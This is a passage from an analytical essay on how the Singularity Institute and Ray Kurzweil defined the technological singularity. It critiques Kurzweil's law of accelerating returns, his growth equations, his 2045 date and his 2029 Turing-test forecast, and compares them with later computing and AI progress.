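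The Institute kept Vinge's argument that several technologies lead to the same place, though its list differed from his. Brain scans followed by computer emulation were on it, and networks that "wake up" were not. It kept the image of the black hole as well. A passage from the Institute that another blog post, *The Singularity Institute* (2004), reproduces explains the name by saying that "our model of the future breaks down" once there are smarter minds in it. By then the prediction horizon was a reason for the name more than a part of the definition. (Yudkowsky separated the two completely in 2007, when he assigned them to different schools of thought.)

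The larger change was in what people were supposed to do about the singularity. Vinge had argued that nobody could prevent it if it was possible, and had offered signs to watch for. Defining it as the creation of something made it an event people could set out to cause and ask others to pay for. When the Institute relaunched its website on 1 October 2002, the new pages Yudkowsky (2002) announced included "Why Work Toward the Singularity" and "Why Small Donations Matter".

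Such a project has to assume that its results are at least partly foreseeable. In 1998 Yudkowsky had avoided this problem by trusting a superintelligence to work out what is good better than people could. He thought that giving it arbitrary goals was dangerous. He later called everything he had written up to 2002 obsolete. The relaunched site also had an introduction to "Friendly AI", the Institute's name for artificial intelligence designed to be good for people. If designers could fix a machine's goals reliably, people would be like the weak chess player, who cannot follow the moves but has good reason to expect a particular result.

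## Kurzweil's 2005 definition: a period of irreversible change

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil defined the singularity as "a future period" in which the pace of technological change will be "so rapid, its impact so deep ...". The definition is on page 7, in the opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, which the Kurzweil Library hosts online. It doesn't mention minds, whereas the Singularity Institute had reduced the singularity to the creation of a smarter-than-human mind. Kurzweil's books took the word to a much wider audience.

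This definition makes the singularity a period, so it needn't happen on any particular day. Kurzweil wasn't strict about this. A few lines earlier he had called it "a transforming event", and two pages later he described the world "post-Singularity", as if the period would have ended.

Kurzweil's definition calls the change "so rapid" but gives no figure for its pace. In the questions and answers that accompanied *The Singularity Is Near*, he measured it against human ability, writing that the singularity comes when progress is too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He set the date at 2045. By a deep impact he meant a change in the ideas that give people's lives meaning, from business models to death. Irreversibility is the easiest condition to meet, since farming and the steam engine arguably also transformed human life permanently. The definition therefore distinguishes the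 singularity from earlier changes mainly by its pace.

The wording of Kurzweil's definition does not require artificial intelligence. If medicine abolished ageing within five years and permanently changed everyone's life, that might qualify, even if nobody had built or become anything smarter than a person. Kurzweil himself, though, expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and then drive most of the change. His definition still treats superhuman intelligence as a means to that change, while Vinge considered it the essential feature of the singularity.

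### From a rupture to a period

Four years earlier, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) had defined the singularity as "a rupture in the fabric of human history" caused by extremely fast and far-reaching technological change. The same definition appears in a copy of the essay that J. R. Molloy posted to a mailing list on 24 February 2001, when it was still called "The Singularity is Near: A Book Précis". In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time, Kurzweil spoke of "a point" at which progress would be so rapid that history appeared to rupture.

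By 2005 Kurzweil was describing the singularity as a period in which human life is transformed, instead of a point at which history ruptures. His February 2002 dialogue with Max More shows part of this change. In it, More distinguished between a "wall", beyond which nobody can say anything useful, and a "surge", a historically brief passage into a posthuman condition. Kurzweil answered that his models implied at least a surge, though he still spoke of a tear in the fabric of history. *Exploring the ‘Singularity’* attributes another wording to Kurzweil and many transhumanists, in which the singularity is "a future time when" change is too fast for people to imagine what will happen. This wording could also describe a period, but it defines the singularity by people's inability to imagine what comes next, a criterion Kurzweil left out of the 2005 definition.

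In the book, Kurzweil still described a rupture, but only an apparent one. He wrote that growth rates "will still be finite" but so extreme that they will seem to rupture history, at least from the perspective of "unenhanced biological humanity". *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006), a magazine article, repeated the new definition almost unchanged.

Critics didn't always notice the revision. In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, had attacked the singularity while citing only the 2001 essay. His complaint was fair with regard to the definition, but the theory behind it had changed much less.

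### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil expects such a period because of what he calls the law of accelerating returns. He argues that evolution uses the results of each stage to build the next. DNA let living things record which biological experiments had worked, which made later experiments faster. Engineers likewise use today's computers to design tomorrow's. Each stage therefore takes less time than the one before, and Kurzweil concludes that the rate of progress rises exponentially. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, so he draws a single curve from the first cells to the World Wide Web.

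Better tools speed up the next stage only if that stage isn't harder by the same amount. Good left this condition out of his argument about machines designing machines, and Kurzweil's law requires it to hold for the whole history of life.

Kurzweil defends the law against the objection that growth runs out of room by arguing that when one method approaches its limit, another takes over. He accepts that any particular technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off, just as rabbits introduced to Australia multiply quickly until food and space run short. But computing had already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits to continue the trend.

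A chain of S-curves produces exponential growth only under certain conditions. Suppose each new method improves performance a thousandfold and takes twenty years to run its course. Performance then doubles every two years on average, as long as new methods keep arriving. If each method takes longer than the last, or improves performance by a smaller factor, average growth slows. As evidence that a successor would always be ready, Kurzweil pointed out that one had been ready at least four times. He also argued that an evolutionary process draws on its own growing order and on the variety of its surroundings, neither of which is likely to run out this century. This may explain why people will keep looking for better methods, but it doesn't show that better methods will always exist.

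Kurzweil then argued that the exponential growth of computing was itself speeding up. He had plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth makes a straight line, and the line curved upwards. Speed for a given cost had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He explained that people spend more on improving computing as it becomes more cost-effective. In the 1940s the computer industry was a handful of projects, and by 2005 its revenue was more than a trillion dollars a year.

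For technology in general, Kurzweil estimated that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes in method, was doubling every decade. His best-known figure comes from this estimate. It says that the twenty-first century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it reaches by its end, since 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the total is about 14,800 years, and the century of progress that he expected within 25 years would take 30.

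These corrections matter little. A bigger problem is that nobody knows how to measure a year of progress. Computing speed per dollar is fairly well defined, but the number of paradigm shifts in a century depends on what the person counting thinks is important.

### The model and its double exponential

Kurzweil also expressed the law in equations for computing. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V is the computing power that a dollar buys, and N is the amount people spend on computing. He assumed that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to all the computing in use, which is N times V. Together these give

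W′ = k·N·W

where k is a constant. If N never changes, W grows exponentially. But Kurzweil assumed that spending also grows at a constant percentage rate, so N = c·e^(at), where c is the spending at the start and a is its growth rate.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by W. The left side becomes W′/W, which is the rate of change of ln W, the natural logarithm of W. So

(ln W)′ = k·c·e^(at)

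and integrating over time gives

ln W = (kc/a)·e^(at) + constant

The logarithm of W grows exponentially, so W is a double exponential. It grows very fast but is finite at every date, because e^(at) is.

The solution that Kurzweil printed is different, and it is a mistake. It simplifies to a constant raised to the power t², and Sandberg repeats it as exp(Ct²). In that formula the percentage growth rate rises by the same amount each year, which would happen only if spending also rose by the same amount each year. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his data, however, is a true double exponential:

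calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

On this curve the doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 in 1950 and 1.2 in 2000, fairly close to the doubling times he reported.

### What happens if spending responds to knowledge

Sandberg objects to the assumption that spending, N, grows at its own steady rate, because knowledge, W, ought to make the economy richer and leave more to spend. If N is proportional to W, then W′ is proportional to W², and knowledge grows hyperbolically.

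The table compares three cases. In each, W starts at 1 and initially grows by 2% a year.

| Year | Spending constant | Spending grows 2% a year | Spending proportional to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 5.57 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 595 | – |
| 150 | 20.1 | 194 million | – |

Kurzweil cannot easily dismiss the objection, because he explains the second layer of growth by saying that spending rises when computing becomes more cost-effective. His equations leave out this feedback from knowledge to spending.

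Kurzweil knew of the problem long before Sandberg raised it. In February 1999, Hans Moravec told him by email that making V proportional to W was too pessimistic, because independent inventions multiply each other's effects. If one invention halves the computation a task needs and another doubles the computation that a given number of circuit gates can do, together they improve performance fourfold. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, therefore set V = exp(W). If computers also do all the research, so that W′ = V, the solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative at first and computing power becomes infinite when t reaches 0.

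The two men agreed that this was too optimistic, since new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. Moravec tried weaker assumptions and kept getting an infinite result. In the dialogue with More, Kurzweil reported that his own model also gave an infinite result if resources grew in step with knowledge. Total computing power is then W², and a constant contribution from human researchers makes the equation W′ = W² + 1. Its solution, W = tan t, becomes infinite at t = π/2. Moravec (2003) later confirmed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any exponent above 1 produces an infinity.

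Kurzweil gave two reasons for rejecting the infinite versions, in an exchange with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes. First, he found it hard to justify in theory that knowledge should grow at a rate proportional to a power of itself greater than 1. He compared knowledge to the internet. When the number of users doubles, the internet serves twice as many people, but its value to each of them rises only with the logarithm of the number of users. Going from one million users to two million would make it about 5% more valuable to each. If knowledge (W) works like this, its growth rate is proportional to W·log W, which again gives a double exponential. Second, he thought infinite information so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out anything faster.

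The logarithm does keep his model from reaching a finite-time singularity. Sandberg wrote that any positive feedback from knowledge to spending would lead to one, but this is slightly too strong. If spending is proportional to 1 + ln W, it depends on knowledge, yet growth still follows the middle column of the table exactly.

The logarithm is less clearly right, because the usefulness of a network to its members is only a loose guide to how fast researchers discover things. Infinite knowledge is impossible, but as Sandberg argued against economists who had reasoned like Kurzweil, that doesn't show that a hyperbolic formula is wrong in the years before it breaks down. The data on computers don't settle the question either, because a hyperbolic curve would also produce a doubling time that falls from three years to two and then to one. Kurzweil acknowledged how much depended on his choice.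 He told More that he assumed the formulas "stop just short" of infinity, and that the difference between a wall and a surge came from "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions".

### Ulam's sentence as a statement about exponentials

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil presented von Neumann as someone who had recognized exponential growth early. He quoted Ulam's sentence as von Neumann's own, left out the words about the mode of human life, and found "two important observations" in the rest. He took the first, acceleration, to mean that progress keeps multiplying by a constant factor. He took the second, singularity, to mean that exponential growth is almost unnoticeable until it reaches "the knee of the curve", after which it becomes explosive.

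The sentence contains neither observation, and the knee is only a product of the chart's scale. In complex analysis, the exponential function has an essential singularity, but it is at infinity, so it does not correspond to any date.

Kurzweil introduced the word "singularity" with a graph of 1/x rising to infinity, but then wrote that technological growth would involve no mathematical discontinuity. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* points out that the mathematical term applies when a growth rate goes to infinity. Kurzweil's version is not a singularity by that standard, and he would presumably agree. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he told the writer Kevin Kelly that the metaphor referred to a black hole's event horizon, not to a point of infinity.

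Kurzweil added that an event horizon is difficult to see past because densities there are very large, though not infinite. This is wrong, because a horizon hides what is inside by letting nothing out, even if the matter at the horizon is thin. The metaphor still made sense, because an exponential curve has no special date of its own. Kurzweil needed something outside the curve to mark the singularity, and he used the limits of an observer.

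### Merging with machines

Vinge wrote in 1993 that superhuman intelligence would end the human era. Kurzweil expected people to become part of the new intelligence. He thought that by around 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would connect neurons to computers from inside the brain's capillaries. Biological intelligence is more or less fixed, but he expected the machine part to at least double every year, so it would soon do most of the thinking.

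Two of Vinge's four routes to the singularity involved enhancing people, but he didn't assume that the outcome would still count as human. Kurzweil insisted that it would. "Future machines will be human, even if they are not biological," he wrote in *The Six Epochs*, because they would come from human civilisation and from designs based on the brain. When More spoke of the "remaining human future", Kurzweil objected that the period after the singularity would be "post biological" rather than "post human". He added that this was at least what people needed to strive for, so his claim was partly a hope.

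Much of this disagreement with Vinge is about what "human" means. If anything that descends from human civilisation is human, then the human era can't end as long as the machines survive, even if they replace everyone. Descent is also a weak reason to call machines human, since cars come entirely from human designs and nobody calls them human. A better reason would be that the machines were copied from the brain. Engineers did not build today's leading AI models that way, though they did train them largely on things people wrote.

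The main difference is that in Kurzweil's version people alive at the time can merge with the machines, and he thought this should remove much of the fear. But if the machine part of a mind starts out equal to the biological part and doubles every year, it will be about a thousand times larger after ten years. Vinge's worry about the thimbleful of dye in the Atlantic would then apply to everyone who had merged. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil argued that machine intelligence should still be considered human, but he also wrote, less reassuringly, that implants would make people more "machine" than "human", and that superintelligence "by its nature cannot be controlled".

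Kurzweil expected history to appear to rupture only to people who refused to merge with machines. Those who enhanced themselves would get better at understanding change as it sped up, so somebody would always be able to follow it. Bostrom had complained in 1997 that defining the singularity by a failure of prediction made it depend on the observer. Kurzweil accepted this dependence and made it part of his account.

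He was less clear about what unenhanced people would experience. In his early talk, *The Singularity*, he said that people who stayed biological "really won't notice it", except that machines would seem to be their "transcendent servants", meeting all their needs with a tiny fraction of the machines' mental output. This is odd, because they are the one group that faces a rupture in history. Perhaps he meant that their daily lives would be comfortable while the technology around them became incomprehensible.

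Kurzweil also rejected Vinge's opaque wall. He found it "difficult, although not impossible" to look beyond the event horizon, and thought people could think abstractly enough to say meaningful things about life there. He noted that physicists draw conclusions about the inside of black holes even though nobody has been in one. This is close to Hanson's position in 1998, but Kurzweil went much further and filled his book with specific predictions, such as robots that reverse ageing, shared virtual bodies, and swarms of tiny machines that imitate solid objects. An argument that people can grasp the general nature of a superhuman civilisation doesn't support predictions this detailed.

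### Modis and the milestones

Kurzweil uses a chart of milestones to argue that acceleration reaches back to the origin of life. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, and the events fall close to a straight line.

The line doesn't show exponential growth. According to Kurzweil's caption, two billion years passed between the origin of life and the first cells, and fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. In both cases the gap is roughly half the time from the first event to the present. If every gap is half the time remaining, infinitely many events fit in before the present, so the chart taken literally shows hyperbolic progress that reached its singularity at about the time he drew it. A rate that doubles every decade can't have been doing so for long either,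 since in a thousand years it would rise by a factor of about 10³⁰. (Kurzweil claimed this doubling only for the present.)

A likely explanation is that people remember recent events in more detail. Few would list two Bronze Age inventions made fourteen years apart as separate milestones. Kurzweil anticipated the complaint that he had chosen events to suit his argument, so he combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which showed the same trend. But if all the compilers find recent history more eventful, adding more lists won't correct the bias.

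Theodore Modis, a physicist, had gathered milestones of this kind before Kurzweil used them, and had grouped them into 28 clusters. Modis later recalled that a journal asked him and four other members of its editorial board to review *The Singularity Is Near*. He titled his review *The Singularity Myth* (Modis, 2006). According to Sandberg, he criticised Kurzweil's methods, the assumption that technology keeps accelerating, and the supposed independence of the data. The chart gives reason to doubt that independence, because two of its fifteen lists carry Modis's own name. He had drawn on other people's lists, so they probably repeat some of the same information.

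Modis had fitted a different curve to the milestones. He assumed that a milestone added more complexity the sooner the next one followed. He found that total complexity followed a single S-curve with the present near its midpoint, which implied that the rate of change was about to peak and then fall.

An S-curve of the usual logistic type looks exponential at first, and even at its midpoint an exponential that began the same way is only twice as high. A factor of two is easy to miss with 28 dates, many of them uncertain. Modis's conclusion is therefore no more secure than Kurzweil's, and it has the same bias towards recent events.

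Modis's objection to the chain of S-curves is more useful. In *there will be no singularity extended* (2011), he agreed that a new S-curve may start where an old one leaves off, but argued that growth is slow in between. He concluded that there would be no runaway exponential trends before the middle of the century. Kurzweil had already noticed such pauses in his charts of memory and communications, and regarded them as ripples on an exponential trend. A badly timed pause could delay his singularity by years without refuting the law. To refute it, Modis would have to show that the pauses are getting longer or the new curves less steep.

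Modis later tested the two forecasts against events. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he calculated that an exponential trend would have produced new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and reported that none had appeared. His own S-curve puts the next milestone at around 2033, and he suggests it might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The result of the test depends on what the judge counts as a milestone. A future historian might well choose the language models that researchers were training in 2018, which few people at the time would have ranked with the invention of writing.

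### The six epochs and the charge of religion

Modis wrote that he had kept his distance from a growing "cult" around the subject. *Singularity Schtick*, a Scientific American blog post, uses the same word, along with "rapture of the geeks", a reference to the Christian belief that God will suddenly carry the faithful up to heaven. Kurzweil's writing makes the comparison with religion easy. He described discovering the singularity as a "progressive awakening", promised that people would live as long as they wanted, and used the word "singularitarian" for someone who understands the singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life.

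The more serious criticism is that Kurzweil's account is teleological, meaning that it treats history as heading towards a goal. He divides the past and future of the universe into six epochs, according to where information is stored and processed. In the first four, it is in atoms, DNA, brains and technology, in that order. The singularity begins with the fifth, when technology merges with human intelligence. In the sixth, intelligence spreads outwards from Earth and turns "dumb" matter into "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence". Kurzweil calls this "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe".

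Ordinary evolutionary theory does not include the direction that Kurzweil's milestones suggest. They run from reptiles through mammals, primates and upright apes to the personal computer because he followed the one branch that led to humans. Any sequence traced backwards from the present will seem to lead up to it. Most life has remained bacterial for billions of years.

More, who expected a singularity himself, had raised both worries in 2002. He feared that the idea would attract people looking for salvation, especially if they thought it would arrive on a fixed date through other people's work. He knew enthusiasts for life extension who didn't seem to exercise or eat well because they were counting on medicine to cure ageing in time. Kurzweil also disliked such passivity, but suggested that people might have a longing for salvation "precisely to anticipate the Singularity", and that perhaps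 religion had hijacked the singularity rather than the reverse. More asked who could have given people this longing, since he saw no evidence that anyone had designed them. He thought it was more likely a side effect of wanting to solve problems. Kurzweil's suggestion is the kind of thinking his critics accuse him of, and More's explanation is much better.

A forecast can resemble religion and still be true. Whether computing gets cheaper and whether machines come to think as well as people are questions of fact, whatever anyone hopes. The charge is most damaging to the sixth epoch, for which Kurzweil has almost no evidence. He extends that epoch to possible ways around the speed of light, though he admits that these are highly speculative. Someone could reject it and still accept the law of accelerating returns, the merger and the definition on page 7.

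Kurzweil's claim of inevitability is harder to separate from the rest of his account. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) criticises him for treating an exponential trend as proof that the singularity must come. He had told More that stopping technological progress was "essentially impossible", since two world wars and the Great Depression had made no lasting difference to the trends. He compared ethical and legal obstacles to stones in a river. More found the trends persuasive but thought they were only highly likely to continue. He wrote that a terrorist attack with an infectious disease might set progress back for a long time, and that even a brief local delay could kill a patient waiting for a stem-cell treatment. Kurzweil left more room for choice when he discussed dangers. In 2005 he wrote that the singularity would also increase people's power to act on their destructive inclinations,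 "so its full story has not yet been written".

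## Kurzweil's date of 2045: calculation, objections and record

Kurzweil calculated the date 2045 in *The Singularity Is Near* by projecting how much computing hardware the world would make each year. He needed a separate calculation because his definition of the singularity doesn't specify how fast technology must change before it has begun. The date is fifteen years after the end of Vinge's range and sixteen years after 2029, the year by which Kurzweil expects a machine to match human intelligence.

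### The arithmetic

Kurzweil spreads the calculation over pages 113 to 120, and AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page from a research project on the future of AI, puts the steps in order. He estimated that one human brain performs about 10¹⁶ calculations per second. If there are roughly 10¹⁰ people, all living brains together perform about 10²⁶. For the early 2030s he then reasoned as follows:

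1. $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will spend $10¹² (a trillion dollars) a year on computing, up from more than $10¹¹ in 2005. That is a billion times $1,000.
3. A year's new hardware will therefore perform 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, as many as all human brains.

He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. The same trillion dollars would then buy 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second, a billion times the capacity of all the human brains alive when he wrote. He set the date at 2045 and called the change "a profound and disruptive transformation in human capability" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*).

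The two hardware prices don't fit together very well. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about 30 doublings, so computing per dollar would have to double about every five months between 2032 and 2045. The curve that Kurzweil fitted to his own data rises more slowly. It reaches 10¹⁷ at the end of 2025, several years early, but doesn't reach 10²⁶ until 2048. On this curve, a year's output in 2045 would be tens of millions of times human capacity, well short of a billion.

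### Why a billion?

Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would not come in the early 2030s, because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. He didn't derive the multiple of a billion from anything and could have chosen another. His curve shows how much the date depends on that choice if spending stays at a trillion dollars a year.

| A year's new hardware, compared with all human brains | Year on Kurzweil's curve |
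|---|---|
| Equal | 2025 |
| A thousand times | 2034 |
| A million times | 2041 |
| A billion times | 2048 |
| A trillion times | 2055 |

Each extra factor of a thousand adds only six to eight years, so even a badly chosen threshold gives a date within a few decades. But the first and fourth rows are 23 years apart, and the argument provides no basis for choosing between rows. AI Impacts suggests that a billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should surely have happened, but sees no reason why the events of the early 2030s wouldn't already be disruptive.

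On Kurzweil's assumptions, factories in 2032 would be producing machines with the combined capacity of all human brains every year. He thought these machines would be better than brains of equal capacity because they remember accurately and always run at full power. It is hard to see how human life could avoid being "irreversibly transformed" by that. He could reply that people might still be able to follow events in 2032, and that his singularity begins only when they can't. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how well people understand events, which the calculation doesn't measure.

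AI Impacts also lists some smaller gaps in Kurzweil's argument. One is that he compares the hardware made in one year with all the brains in existence, when he should count all the hardware in use. If output doubles every year, the total in use is at most about twice the latest year's output, so correcting the error moves the date by a year or less. A more serious gap is that machines can have some advantages over brains without being better overall.

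The Los Angeles Times review raised a different objection, that new technology reaches social life "at a snail's pace" and some never does, for lack of investment or enthusiasm. Kurzweil's calculation counts hardware when it is manufactured, but his definition of the singularity requires human life to change. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil pointed to social media and smartphones, which went from almost nothing in 2005 to being used throughout the day by most of the world's people. This shows that billions of people can adopt a technology within two decades, although that is still slow compared with hardware that doubles every few months.

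### The forecast for 2029 and the bet

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. In 2005 he wrote that both the hardware and the software for human intelligence would exist by the end of the 2020s. The 2029 prediction requires only one machine as capable as one person, so it doesn't depend on the factor of a billion used to calculate 2045. It could be right even if 2045 is decades too early.

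In 2002 Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, bet against Kurzweil through the website Long Bets. Each man put up $10,000, and the money goes to a charity the winner chooses. Under their rules, three judges each interview the computer and three human volunteers for two hours apiece. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the volunteers.

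Kapor argued that people understand the world through their bodies and emotions, and that a machine that had learned mainly by reading would be recognizable as a machine. Kurzweil thought a machine could learn enough from what people have written, and expected it to have virtual experiences as well.

Machines have already passed much easier versions of the test. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges in five-minute conversations chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when they had told it to play a particular kind of person. The bet, which runs until the end of 2029, requires two hours with a determined judge.

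The test also measures how well a machine can pretend to be human. Kurzweil notes that a program able to solve any maths problem instantly would have to hide this, or the judges would know it was a machine. He concludes that a machine good enough to pass will already be far beyond the best people in most fields. But a machine that capable could also fail because it was bad at pretending, or because its makers had trained it not to pretend. Kapor could therefore win the bet even if Kurzweil was right about machine intelligence.

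According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, Kurzweil has also repeatedly made a stronger claim, that AI will match people at every human activity by 2029. Winning the bet wouldn't establish this, because two hours of typed conversation can't show whether a machine can nurse a patient or repair a roof.

Other forecasters have moved towards Kurzweil's date. He cites a 2018 survey in which AI experts' combined forecast put human-level machine intelligence around 2060. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the consensus ranged from the 2040s to the 2050s while he was writing early drafts of the book. By May 2022 it matched his date of 2029, and for a time it was as early as 2026. This counts in his favour because he had kept to 2029 since a time when many people thought no machine would ever pass the Turing test.

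His general record is harder to score because many of his forecasts are loosely worded, so the result depends a good deal on who judges them. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that in 2010 he put his own accuracy at 86%, while some independent estimates were much lower.

### Allen and Greaves on the complexity of the brain

Kurzweil acknowledged in 2005 that hardware able to perform as many calculations as a brain would still need software, and called the hardware "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain. According to AI Impacts, he argued that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling every year, that databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, and that working models of the brain followed soon after the data. AI Impacts objects that he never compared this progress with progress in hardware or worked out when it would be complete,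 so a reader can't tell whether the software would be ready in time.

Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves attacked this part of the argument in "The Singularity Isn't Near", published by *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They allowed that a singularity might happen one day, but wrote that the law of accelerating returns was not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". They also thought that nobody could write software with human-level intelligence without first understanding human thought scientifically. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake", meaning that as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Allen and Greaves were applying to neuroscience a difficulty that Good had left out of his argument.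 They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

Kurzweil replied within days. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict the behaviour of a gas even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. Progress in computing as a whole might likewise be regular even if individual projects are not. The comparison shows that such regularity is possible, but nobody has derived Kurzweil's law from the behaviour of engineers the way physicists can derive the gas laws from the behaviour of molecules.

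Kurzweil had a better answer on software. A production planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. Progress on other kinds of problems may have been much slower, but this example shows that software doesn't always lag behind hardware.

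He also argued that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen thought. The human genome, once compressed, comes to about 50 million bytes, and he attributed roughly half of that to the brain. This is far too little to specify each of the brain's trillions of connections separately, so the brain must repeat a limited number of designs many times.

That argument is sound but limited, because a short description can still be very hard to understand. The genome works only through the chemistry of a developing body, and a grown brain also contains what the person has learned. Still, today's AI models can fairly be described as small designs that learn a great deal, since their training programs are tiny compared with the networks they produce.

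Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves all expected human-level software to depend on understanding human intelligence, but so far AI has advanced without that understanding. Engineers often can't explain how a neural network they have trained works. By 2024 Kurzweil was listing this as a strength of neural networks, which let people solve problems "without understanding them". This is a better answer to Allen and Greaves than any he gave in 2011, because AI researchers have avoided the complexity brake, though it may be real in neuroscience.

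### What $1,000 has bought since 2005

Kurzweil reports that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he was writing the 2024 book as in 2005. He concludes that "we have kept on schedule for the Singularity". *The New Republic's The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* also describes many of his long-range claims about computing power as very accurate.

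Computing per dollar has improved enormously, but about twenty times less than Kurzweil forecast. An improvement of 11,200 times over 18 years is about 13.5 doublings, or one every sixteen months, which is the figure he gives in the same book. His 2005 curve, with one doubling a year, rises by a factor of about 200,000 over the same period.

The change in pace is more damaging than the shortfall. Kurzweil had claimed that the doubling time was shrinking and had reached one year by 2001, but by his own later figures it has since lengthened to sixteen months. The second layer of exponential growth, which his equations for computing were meant to explain, has not appeared in these two decades.

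Current prices tell a similar story, though the size of the gap depends on what counts as a calculation. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for consumers, went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. Nvidia advertises about 3.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for it, using very low-precision arithmetic that suits AI and a shortcut that skips zeros. With ordinary 32-bit arithmetic it manages about 10¹⁴. So $1,000 bought between 5 × 10¹³ and 1.7 × 10¹⁵, while the curve for that month stands at 5 × 10¹⁶. That is 30 times too high on the most generous count and nearly 1,000 times too high on the strictest. (Allowing for inflation would roughly halve these gaps.)

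The first half of the 2045 calculation could still come true. If computing power per dollar doubled every sixteen months from the generous figure, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second by about 2033. The second half is much less likely, because the 30 further doublings it needs would take 40 years at that pace, and the year's output would not reach a billion times human capacity until the early 2070s. Spending ten times as much would bring that date forward by only about four and a half years.

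### Brain scanning and the route AI took

Scanning has also progressed, but it is nowhere near covering a whole human brain. In 1986 biologists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the nervous system of a tiny worm, which has 302 neurons. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000. The number of neurons mapped therefore doubled roughly every four years. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. In 2024 researchers at Harvard and Google published a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue, around a millionth of the whole brain.

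Kurzweil's forecast was about resolution, which is a different measure, and electron microscopes could show individual connections long before 2005. The difficulty has been to slice, photograph and trace enough tissue, which has to be dead. He had expected robots the size of blood cells to scan living brains from inside. Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news article from 2026, notes that medical researchers are studying tiny robots to deliver drugs, but that nobody has demonstrated the uses Kurzweil predicts.

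AI has advanced far more than the slow progress of brain scanning would suggest, partly because researchers have found ways to get more out of each calculation. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI models' capabilities in recent years. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was writing about how AI companies might limit their own pace and did not refer to Kurzweil. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations each.

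Kurzweil gave the same number, 10²⁶ calculations, for all human brains, but his figure is per second and Anthropic's is for the whole of training. On his estimates, a single brain would need about 317 years to do that many. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on LessWrong, the training total includes reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. One participant points out that "most" allows for the possibility that the largest models used more.

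*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of Kaplan's evidence. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, had almost the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. On a scale that combines many tests of ability, they scored 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than all three but scored 137, lower than o1 and o3. Reinforcement learning also uses computing power, so these scores don't isolate the effect of better algorithms, but they show that models with similar pretraining loss can end up with very different abilities.

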